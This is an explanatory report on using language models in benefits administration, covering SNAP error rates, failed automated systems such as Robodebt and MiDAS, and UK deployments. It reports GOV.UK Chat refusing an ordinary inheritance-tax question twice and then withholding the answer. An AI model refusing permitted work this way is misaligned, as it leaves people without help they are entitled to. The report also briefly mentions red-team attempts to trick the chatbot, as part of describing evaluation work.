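# Specifying and Auditing Language Model Behaviour in Welfare and Benefits Administration

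## How benefits are administered and where language models come in

Welfare benefits are payments or services that a government owes to people who meet conditions in law, such as a low income, a disability or the loss of a job. Officials at public agencies collect facts about each person, apply the rules to them, and then pay, refuse or stop the benefit. Most of this work is reading and writing, and the rules are long. Colorado's code on labor and employment alone is nearly 400,000 words long. Agencies have therefore begun to use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produce text by computing what is likely to follow the text they receive.

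### One claim from start to finish

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, is a useful example because its rules are public and the US government measures its errors. In fiscal year 2024 it served an average of 41.7 million people a month, who received about $187 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2025). The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) writes the national rules, and the states, or in some states the counties, handle the claims.

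A household begins a claim by filing a form, which at first needs only a name, an address and a signature. Benefits run from the filing date, so the federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, require states to encourage people to file on the day they first call or visit. A helper who advises someone to gather every payslip before applying may cost that person money.

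An adjudicator, the official who decides entitlement, then interviews a member of the household. SNAP offices call this official an eligibility worker, while "caseworker" covers anyone who helps claimants or handles their cases. USDA requires states to hold the interview early enough for an eligible household to get benefits within 30 days of filing, or within seven days in urgent cases (*Regulatory Basis for Interviews*). In the interview, the adjudicator fills gaps in the form, resolves inconsistencies and lists the documents the household still has to send. The Connecticut Department of Social Services gives claimants ten days from the interview to send them. Meanwhile, the state checks declared income against other government records by computer.

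The agency then makes its determination, the formal decision on whether the household is entitled to benefits and to how much. Ordinarily, gross monthly income may not exceed 130 percent of the federal poverty level, and net income (income after deductions) may not exceed 100 percent. Assets may not exceed $3,000 in fiscal year 2026. Households with an elderly or disabled member face looser tests, and people already on certain other benefits skip the financial tests. The monthly benefit is the maximum for the household's size minus 30 percent of its net income, so each $100 of monthly income that an adjudicator wrongly counts reduces the benefit by about $30 a month.

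By law, only "merit staff", meaning state civil servants employed under merit rules, may conduct the interview or certify a household, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a study of automation in US benefits agencies. Contractors may answer phones and, since 2020, may also screen callers for eligibility and help with applications if USDA approves.

The state pays by loading the money onto a card that works like a debit card but buys only food. The household must then report certain changes, such as income rising above the 130 percent line, and an adjudicator adjusts the award. If the adjudicator cuts or stops the benefits, the agency sends a notice. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) requires the notice to state that benefits can continue during an appeal and that the household will have to repay the money if it loses. The household has to prove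 its eligibility again every six months to two years or so, depending on the state.

When the agency discovers that it paid a household too much, its staff open a claim against the household and classify the cause as an agency error, an honest mistake by the household or an intentional violation. Fraud investigators handle the intentional cases. The household owes the money whatever the cause. In *FNS 810 Agency Error (AE) Claims* (2017), North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS) tells its staff that responsibility for the debt depends on "who used the benefits," not on whose mistake it was.

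A claimant who disputes a decision can ask for a fair hearing, where a hearing official reviews the case. Oklahoma Human Services, following the federal rule, must hold the hearing and give its decision within 60 days of the request. In Connecticut, a household that requests a hearing within ten days of the notice keeps its old benefit in the meantime, provided its benefit period has not run out. If a household lost benefits because of the agency's error, the agency must restore them.

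Other programs follow the same basic steps but involve different parties. In US unemployment insurance, the former employer gets notice of the claim and may contest it, for instance by alleging that the worker quit. The adjudicator then questions both sides, sometimes for weeks, and either side can appeal to an administrative law judge.

### The errors and who bears them

The errors that matter most include wrongful denials, underpayments and overpayments. A wrongful denial is the refusal, reduction or ending of a benefit to which the person was entitled. The claimant suffers immediately, through missed meals or unpaid rent, and the error stands unless the claimant appeals or the agency notices. An underpayment is an award that the agency set too low or failed to raise when circumstances changed. The claimant often doesn't know about the loss, since few people can check the calculation themselves.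 An overpayment is money paid beyond entitlement. The loss falls first on public funds, then on the household when the agency asks for money back that the household may already have spent on food.

The last kind happens before any claim exists, when an eligible person hears or reads something discouraging and never applies. That person bears the whole loss, and no case file records it, so its size is hard to know. In 2022 only a quarter of unemployed Americans applied for unemployment insurance, and most of the others said they did not think they were eligible. Many were surely right, but nobody can count those who were wrong because their cases were never decided.

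Some people also miss out on benefits because they apply but do not complete the process. The economists Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East studied this with about a decade of one state's records, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities describes their results in *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* (September 2026). The state refused 35 percent of new applications and 32 percent of renewals for procedural reasons, such as an incomplete process. An unknown share of these households would have failed the income test anyway. But people with no earnings, who were very likely still eligible, lost their benefits at renewal for procedural reasons just as often as everyone else.

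Governments do not weigh these errors equally. The headline measure in SNAP is the payment error rate, which adds overpayments and underpayments together. USDA (2026) put it at 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion, against a 6 percent threshold set by Congress. From fiscal year 2028, states with poor payment accuracy may have to cover part of the cost of benefits. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026) points out that refusing an eligible family does not count toward the rate, and that some states have tried to lower their error rates partly by making it harder for eligible people to get benefits. An agency that buys software to "reduce errors" may therefore be targeting only the errors that count toward the rate.

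### How often people get it wrong

Judging a language model in this field requires a human baseline, and the human record is poor. For refusals, the main US figure is the case and procedural error rate, the share of SNAP denials, terminations and suspensions in which the state broke the rules, for example by making the wrong decision, sending an unclear or late notice, or skipping a step. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives 23 percent for fiscal year 2016, 34 percent for 2019 and 44.5 percent for 2023.

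In 2023, the decision itself was inaccurate in 17 percent of SNAP denials. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, write that 44 percent of denials "are incorrect", but much of the rest of that figure came from problems with notices and procedures. The 17 percent is the nearest published figure to a rate of wrongful denial, and it is a share of refused applications and stopped benefits, not of all applications. Procedural errors can also do harm, because a person who gets an unclear notice may not know what to contest.

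The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives the newest national figure, 43.81 percent for fiscal year 2024. The states ranged from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia, under the same federal law. Georgia's adjudicators are unlikely to misjudge eligibility almost twelve times as often as South Dakota's. Faulty template letters may explain some of the spread, since a single one can put an error in every case where staff use it.

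Unemployment insurance has its own audit, which also covers both substance and procedure. The federal Department of Labor samples 60 to 100 determinations per state each quarter and scores each one on fact collection, application of the law and written reasoning. A state meets the standard if 75 percent of its sample pass. Ho and colleagues calculate that states met it 52 percent of the time from 2010 to 2019.

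The evidence on telephone help comes from test callers who ask questions with known answers. In July 2004, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, called the main help line of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, and asked six common questions 70 times each. Callers got accurate and complete answers on 61 percent of the calls and inaccurate or misleading ones on 29 percent, according to Government Executive's *Medicare help line needs improvement, GAO finds* (2004). In a harder test that year, GAO put 300 policy questions to the call centers that serve doctors and other health care providers, and 4 percent of the answers were correct and complete, as Route Fifty's *Study* (2004) reported. In another round, GAO called the lines of private Medicare drug plans and got a full and accurate answer on about a third of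 864 calls. Staff in the same call center sometimes contradicted one another.

Tax help looks more accurate. In a small 1978 test of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) phone line, GAO found about 87 percent of answers correct, but only 79 percent when the caller needed a specialist. The IRS later built its own test-call program and reported 91.4 percent accuracy on tax law questions for 2023.

Accuracy depends heavily on what callers ask, which probably explains much of the gap between 61 percent and 4 percent in the same program and year. A chatbot's score of 80 percent on easy questions therefore doesn't show that it is more accurate than human staff. The closest comparison would be the accuracy of SNAP or unemployment phone lines, but Ho and colleagues found no comprehensive system for checking it. Independent researchers who made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021 reached a live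 person on fewer than 40 percent of their calls to unemployment agencies, so many claimants would get no answer without a chatbot.

### What a language model system consists of

The language model is one part of the system that a claimant or caseworker uses, and it produces the text. Its supplier trained it on a vast body of writing, and it stays the same until someone retrains or replaces it. The agency or a contractor adds standing instructions, which the software places before every conversation. They might require the model to keep to SNAP questions, write plainly and send emergencies to a phone line.

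Most such systems also use retrieval, which means fetching passages from chosen documents and giving them to the model to answer from. Typically a search program compares the question with passages in the state's policy manual and picks the few closest matches. Tools are other programs the model can run, such as a benefit calculator or a lookup in the case database. A model does not retain earlier messages on its own, so the software supplies the conversation again at each turn. The instructions, passages, tool results and conversation all reach the model as one long text, and the model extends it a few letters at a time.

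A model can state a false rule as fluently as a true one because it produces both by the same process, so a reader can't tell them apart by tone. For example, the SNAP time limit restricts certain adults who work less than 80 hours a month to three months of benefits. A law of July 2025 extended the limit to people up to age 65 and to those who care for children aged 14 to 18, but most text about the limit is older than that law. Without a current document, a model may well tell a 60-year-old that the limit does not apply, because most of the older text suggests so. New York City's chatbot made this kind of error when it wrongly told landlords that they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers.

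Retrieval removes many of these errors, provided that the manual is up to date and the search finds the right page. SNAP has general work requirements as well as the time limit, and a search can easily return the wrong one. It can also return the right passage but miss an exception ten pages later. An agency can instruct the system to abstain, which means declining to answer when it lacks grounds and referring the person to somebody who can. This helps, but the instruction is only more text in the model's input, so it makes abstaining more likely but does not guarantee it. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, which also gives their users less reason to check.

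### Five uses

Agencies put language models to five uses, and these differ in who sees a mistake first.

When used to answer the public, the model replies to claimants directly, on a website or by phone. A mistake can discourage an eligible person from applying, and it may not be recorded in any case file. Ho and colleagues note that such chatbots also blur the long-standing distinction between general guidance, which anyone may give, and advice on a person's own claim, which agencies have by convention reserved for civil servants.

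When a language model advises caseworkers, a trained person stands between the model and the claimant. The caseworker asks about a rule, gets an answer, often with the passage it is based on, and decides what to tell the claimant. How well this protects the claimant depends on whether the caseworker knows the rule or has time to read the passage.

Agencies can use language models to read and summarise the letters, medical reports, employers' statements and hearing transcripts in a case file. The likely harm is that the summary omits something, which is hard to spot for anyone who hasn't read the file.

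Drafting means the model writes questions or rulings for an official to edit. Magesh and colleagues built a drafting system with Colorado's labor department for disputed unemployment claims. One component lists topics to pursue, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses topics and adds instructions, a second component drafts the questions, and the adjudicator edits them before they are sent.

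Deciding means that the system itself grants, refuses, reduces or stops a benefit. Wisconsin came close to this during the pandemic with an older kind of machine learning, which released held unemployment claims for payment and left the doubtful ones to staff. According to a USDA-commissioned study, SNAP rules require a merit worker to make the final decision on every case. This formally separates drafting from deciding, but in an office with a backlog the worker's decision can amount to a click. A former deputy director at the Department of Labor called it "a little bit concerning" that an official might only have to tick a box under a machine's recommendation.

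## What earlier automated welfare systems got wrong

Governments automated parts of welfare administration long before language models existed, sometimes with disastrous results. Courts or public inquiries examined four of these systems in detail: Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefit checks, Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI. Robodebt and MiDAS used arithmetic and fixed if-then rules, while the Dutch systems picked out people as likely risks. Most of the mistakes lay in the rules that officials chose and in how they treated people afterwards, so an agency could repeat them with far better software.

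### Robodebt

Australia pays benefits fortnightly, and claimants report their earnings for each fortnight, but the tax office's records cover the whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began matching the two to recover supposed overpayments, some dating back to the financial year 2010–11. It relied heavily on income averaging, dividing a person's yearly income by 26 and assuming they earned that amount every fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the method, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful.

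Suppose a person earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, then loses their job and lives on benefits until June.

| | July–December, in work | January–June, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income reported to the benefits office | none required | A$0 |
| Income under averaging (26,000 ÷ 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

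If a person earns A$26,000 in half the year and has no work in the other half, averaging moves half of the wages into the months without work. The person truthfully reported zero income for those months, but the comparison shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of 13 fortnights, or A$13,000. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 a fortnight, the benefit should have been A$450 lower each time, so the department demands 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although the person owes nothing. The tax record is correct, so checking it again would not reveal the error.

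The method can also understate a real debt. If the person had earned the whole A$26,000 during the benefit months and reported none of it, averaging would assign only half of it to those months.

Income averaging works only for people whose pay is the same all year, and many people on benefits have irregular work. It suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as the policy scholar Peter Whiteford explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford noticed the problem in 2017 and thought, "they can't possibly have done that."

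Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued under a later government, gives a broader figure of more than 500,000 victims. The royal commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

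The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected Robodebt's use of income averaging, but each ruling settled only one person's debt. Several oversight bodies also held inquiries. The scheme was still running in 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. The Federal Court found it unlawful late that year, and the government ended it in 2020.

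Redress took much longer. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts. Lawyers went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered information that the settlement had not taken into account. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, of which about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The government's total cost now exceeds A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives the payment deadline as the end of 2026, eleven years after the scheme began. In September Parliament had to pass a special law, listed in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), partly to stop the compensation from counting as income and reducing the victims'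 current benefits.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and settled the amount afterwards. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and for years the authority held that a parent who could not prove payment of the full share had no right to any of the allowance. For example, if childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and a parent could prove payment of all but €200, the authority would have reclaimed the full €10,000. A proportionate rule would have reclaimed about €167.

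It also used a computer model to decide whom to check. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, and called this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials got no explanation of why an application had scored high. The score alone took no money from anyone, but a person whom the model singled out for nationality then faced a rule under which almost any gap in the paperwork was ruinous. (How to test such a model for bias is a separate subject, covered later.)

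Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the practice. The National Ombudsman criticised it in 2017. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and reversed itself only in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), and the cabinet resigned the next month.

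Every parent whom the state recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000. By the end of 2025 the government had paid more than €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 per parent, according to its answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures imply roughly 42,000 parents. About 60 percent received the minimum, so the rest averaged around €56,000. In February 2026 a junior finance minister wrote that the main assessments were complete but that some parents were still waiting for a decision on further losses (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The government aims to finish compensating everyone by the end of 2027, eight years after the Council of State reversed its position.

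### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a harsher penalty. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), automatically issued fraud findings. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan remarked that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, which are fixed series of if-then questions.

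MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages their employers reported and issued a questionnaire when they differed. It made a finding of intentional fraud against anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. It did the same to anyone who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they hadn't meant to give false information. The program could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. According to the claimants' complaint, as summarised by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, MiDAS also spread each person's quarterly income evenly over the weeks, the same error as Robodebt's but over a shorter period.

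The agency's consultant, CSG, had advised it to explain the suspicion on the questionnaire and to make clear that answering was mandatory. The agency's new form did neither. The software then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. After 30 days it began collecting, first by demand letter, then by taking tax refunds and wages. The penalty could reach four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants who sued, faced a penalty of $28,380 on a supposed overpayment of $7,095 because she had not answered a questionnaire. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, since she was no longer claiming benefits.

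Appealing on time did not always prevent collection. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. The agency took his tax refund the following June and did not declare its findings void and return the money until September.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The US Department of Labor and the state's auditor later criticized the legality of the process and the vagueness of the notices. Under a settlement in another lawsuit, the state suspended collection and agreed to review the old findings.

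### Why the MiDAS figures differ

Published accounts differ on how many people the agency wrongly accused (20,000, 40,000 or 44,000) and on the error rate (70, 85 or 93 percent). Most of these figures are sound, but they measure different things.

The fullest count is the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The software alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 percent of these, or about 34,200. Investigators took over the other 22,589 cases after the software flagged them, and the agency reversed 44 percent of those, or about 9,900. In total, the agency reversed about 44,100 findings, or 70 percent.

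The 93 percent figure comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that by the end of 2016 staff had rechecked 22,427 automatic findings and reversed 20,965. This batch probably also explains the "at least 20,000" in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. If all of these cases were among the 40,195 in the final count, staff reversed about 74 percent of the rest, which brings the overall rate down to 85 percent.

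The 40,000 figure was the agency's estimate, made during its review, of how many people it had accused, rightly or wrongly. The final figure was 49,910. Ho and colleagues, like many writers, cite the 40,000 alongside the 93 percent, but the two numbers describe different groups. WCMU's *State unemployment fraud review vindicates over 44-thousand* (2017) reported 44,000 falsely accused people, but that is the number of cases. There were about 1.26 cases per person, so if the reversals were spread evenly, a better estimate is roughly 35,000 people.

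According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases the claimant had still received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. The 93 percent is therefore an error rate for accusations of fraud, not for findings of overpayment.

Far fewer people received payments than had been accused. In August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action settled for $20 million, but the Michigan Supreme Court had limited it in 2019 to people who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015. That left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). A judge approved the payments in January 2024, more than ten years after the system began. In a separate federal case, the contractors paid $180,000.

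### SyRI

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") linked government records to find people likely to be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud. Officials at the Dutch social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects (DutchNews.nl, *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law*, 2020). Seven parties sued the state, and on February 5, 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

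According to ESCR-Net's summary of *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*, the court found that the government's interest in catching fraud did not justify the intrusion into people's lives. A major reason was that the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people listed nor the judges could check them. The law also didn't require officials to tell people that the system had flagged them, so nobody can say how many people it affected.

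Six years after officials devised SyRI, a court ordered the government to stop using it. The government did not appeal, and no compensation followed. The claimants won without proving that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, so an agency that keeps its method secret can lose in court even if the method is accurate.

### Would a human in the loop have prevented this?

Agencies often answer worries about automation by promising "a human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews the machine's output before it takes effect. Of the four cases, only MiDAS has figures that help test whether this works. The agency later reversed 85 percent of the findings that the software had made alone and 44 percent of those that had gone to an investigator. Investigators probably helped, although the agency did not assign cases at random and may have sent them the stronger ones. But the agency still reversed about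 9,900 of the findings that investigators had handled.

The court record suggests why. When staff made the fraud determination themselves, they applied the same logic trees, so an unanswered questionnaire still led to a finding of fraud. CSG had proposed that an examiner review every recommendation, but only examiners who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too punitive, though that hesitation was perhaps the best protection claimants had.

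It also isn't always clear that a human was involved. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another of the claimants who sued. But the log showed "batch", the label for an automatic step, beside the status changes, which happened within seconds of one another and between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

People were involved at every stage of the Dutch childcare cases. Officials reviewed the files and judges upheld the demands for repayment, but the rule itself was wrong, so careful reviewers who followed it reached the wrong result. Many people saw the problem with Robodebt but could not stop the scheme. In the SyRI case, the state argued that officials would investigate before anyone suffered consequences, but the judges found that being on a list still had a significant effect on a person's private life. The Next Web's *Court orders moratorium on black box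 AI that detects welfare fraud* (2020) expressed hope that the ruling would close the "human in the loop" loophole.

The claim that human review prevents such errors is false as agencies usually make it. A reviewer can plausibly prevent them if they can obtain evidence that the software lacks, such as fortnightly payslips, are free to apply the law rather than the software's rule, and find it no harder to disagree with the software than to agree. Controlled trials are needed to test whether reviewers with these advantages catch a language model's mistakes.

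### The missing controls

The four cases suggest five requirements for any system that affects a benefit, whatever technology it uses.

1. The agency needs a legal basis for the exact rule that it automates. General authority to recover overpayments did not make income averaging lawful, and the Robodebt inquiry heard that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. A lawyer who does not answer to the project should confirm in writing that the law permits each rule, and should do so again when the rule changes.

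2. The burden of proof stays with the agency. A mismatch, an average or a risk score may justify asking a question, but it can't prove a debt, and neither can a claimant's silence. People can rarely produce payslips from five years ago. The agency should also reclaim only the part that it can show was not due, which would have spared most of the Dutch parents.

3. Notice has to reach the person and state what the agency believes, on what evidence, and how to dispute it. Courts may accept less than this. A federal appeals court granted two Michigan supervisors immunity in 2023 because the four remaining claimants had received questionnaires, notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money, and no earlier case clearly required more (the opinion is in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). An agency that wants to avoid wrongful findings should measure how many people reply, and treat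 returned mail and unopened messages as failed delivery.

4. Human review must meet the conditions above, and the log must show who did what. Otherwise the agency can't even establish afterwards whether a person made the decision.

5. There must be a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which the agency switches the system off. Michigan had warnings. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and when staff looked again at 7,328 disputed cases that year they confirmed fraud in 8 percent, as FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015) reported. With an error rate that high, a random sample of 100 findings in the first month would have been enough to reveal the problem. The rule should name the sample, the threshold and the official who must act.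 It should also commit the agency to reopening past decisions itself, because people who don't know that a decision was wrong won't ask for their money back.

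## What agencies are running now

British departments publish standard records of many of the algorithms they use, and some also publish evaluations, so outsiders can examine their systems fairly easily. In the UK, language models answer general questions from the public, sort claimants' letters and help office staff with email. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most UK benefits, dropped two prototypes that would have extended their use in casework.

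### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the guidance on the British government's main website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, built the chatbot on Anthropic's Claude models. It opened the chatbot to GOV.UK phone app users on March 26, 2026, seven weeks before the official launch. In those weeks 7,800 people asked 15,000 questions, or about 300 a day, most often about tax, driving and benefits (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). Government helplines take more than 100,000 calls a day, and the app had 563,000 registered users in May (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). GDS had not yet advertised the chatbot, so the early numbers are a poor guide to demand. The chatbot was still experimental in August (GDS, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026).

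In October 2025, the science and technology ministry, DSIT, set out the steps behind each answer in the chatbot's official record. The software first rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. A model then classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something that guidance can answer. If guidance can answer it, the system retrieves relevant pages, drafts an answer from them and links to them. The search covers about 100,000 of the site's more than 700,000 pages, because GDS leaves out documents that may contain personal data or do not suit a chatbot. Finally, to keep the chatbot to general guidance, a language model checks the draft and withholds it if it contains advice or unsuitable language.

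The Government Digital Service (GDS) judges each change to GOV.UK Chat against six criteria, listed in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Answers should follow the retrieved passages, address the question, get the facts right and leave out nothing necessary. The system should also perform consistently and avoid embarrassing the government. GDS uses language models as judges to grade the system's answers against ideal ones. Subject experts read conversation logs, and software flags doubtful live answers for staff to review. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helped GDS attack the system to find weaknesses.

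Before the launch, GDS ran two public pilots.

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

The Government Digital Service (GDS) report *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent. The system answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope, partly because GDS taught it to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. If both figures apply to the same questions, about 79 percent get an accurate answer, 9 percent get an inaccurate one and 12 percent get none.

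GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content, and says that many inaccurate answers cover only part of the question. This standard is demanding, but GDS judges answers against published guidance, so an answer that repeats an outdated page would probably still pass.

The evidence on whether the chatbot helps people is weaker. GDS reports that 73 percent of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 responses, so five people answering differently could have moved either figure by 11 points. GDS also reports that users said it saved them time. According to DSIT's record, earlier tests found it faster than browsing the site but about as fast as using its search box. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average.

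People tried 508 times during the pilots to trick the chatbot into saying something inappropriate or harmful, and GDS reports that its safeguards blocked every attempt. That count would not include any successful attempts that GDS did not notice.

### Outside tests of GOV.UK Chat

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which helps people on low incomes with tax, tried the chatbot in May 2026 and published examples in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot correctly explained whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, but it wrongly told testers that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister.

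In one question about a benefit, the testers wrote that their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to give back their heating payment. The chatbot answered "No", though further down it suggested checking total income. The rule depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, which a pensioner with a small second income could easily exceed. GDS might class the answer as incomplete, but it is wrong for a person who stops reading at "No". LITRG thought the accuracy on tax questions was lower than 90 percent, though it tested only a small number.

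The chatbot can also be too cautious. Flanagan, who writes for the consumer group Which?, asked it how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and it refused twice. On her third attempt, it withheld the answer because the answer might be unclear or amount to professional advice. A claimant who asks whether to report a new partner could also be refused, and needs the refusal to include a phone number or a link to someone who can help.

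Without GOV.UK Chat, some people would ask a general chatbot. GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular consumer assistants on government questions, but does not give the assistants' scores. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested general models on more than 22,000 artificial questions based on GOV.UK. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrongly stated that receiving other benefits for a child would rule out Guardian's Allowance, a payment to people who bring up a child whose parents have died. This error could easily stop an eligible person from claiming. GPT-OSS-20B is a small model that anyone can download, so it probably makes more mistakes than the leading consumer products.

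### Claimants' phone calls and planned chatbots

DWP does not yet let a language model help people make a claim. The minister Andrew Western (2026) confirmed this in *Social Security Benefits*, a written answer to Parliament in April, and said the department was still exploring the idea.

DWP's current phone assistant asks callers why they are calling, recognises their speech and either points them to a website or connects them to an adviser, according to a department record. In January 2026 the department invited bids for a more capable system, with an estimated cost of £23.4 million including tax over up to six years. Callers will explain their problem in their own words, and the software will choose between an adviser, a self-service option and "personalised call deflection" (DWP, *Conversational AI Platform*, 2026). The plan was to choose a supplier in June and start in July.

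Call-sorting software can harm claimants even though it decides nothing about entitlement, because a claimant it wrongly sends to a website may give up. The share of diverted callers who ring again or later miss a deadline would be a better measure of the system than the number of calls it keeps away from advisers.

The government also wants chatbots to support people looking for work. In its plans for a new jobs service, *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026), it promises round-the-clock help by phone and tests of AI conversations. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's top official, has told MPs that chatbots could eventually support people on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people out of work or on low incomes, according to Briefly's *DWP proposes AI chatbots to replace welfare advisors*, a summary of a Register article.

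Anthropic is helping to build a separate assistant for GOV.UK that would go beyond guidance and, according to its announcement, give "tailored advice", starting with employment. In the first pilot, GDS studied how an assistant could help people aged 16 to 24 explore careers, according to the government's roadmap page *GOV.UK app*. Careers are a sensible place to start because a poor suggestion rarely causes anyone to lose income, while tailored advice about benefits would be much riskier.

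### Letters and forms

DWP receives about 25,000 letters a day that are not on its own forms. It calls these letters whitemail. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, the official record published in November 2025, describes software that reads all of them. The software converts each scanned letter to text, removes personal details and looks for signs that the writer may need urgent help, such as mentions of suicide, domestic violence or financial hardship. Trained staff get a daily list of the letters it flags and decide whether to intervene. The software sorts the remaining letters by subject, for example a change of address, so that they reach the right team sooner.

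The model is BART, an older language model from Facebook. It has about 406 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour, which is far fewer than current chatbots have. The software uses BART to classify letters, not to write text. It turns each label into a statement, such as "the writer is in financial hardship", and BART estimates how likely it is that the letter supports the statement. Letters that score above a threshold get the label. A low threshold would give staff too many false alarms, and a high one would miss people in danger.

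DWP's testing was thin for a task this serious. The developers used at least 15 artificial letters per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed, and reported that the model made no errors on them. But a model that misses 18 percent of letters on a theme would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 15 right. If 1 percent of the daily post came from people at risk, that miss rate would mean 45 missed people a day. Artificial letters are also likely to be clearer than letters handwritten by distressed people.

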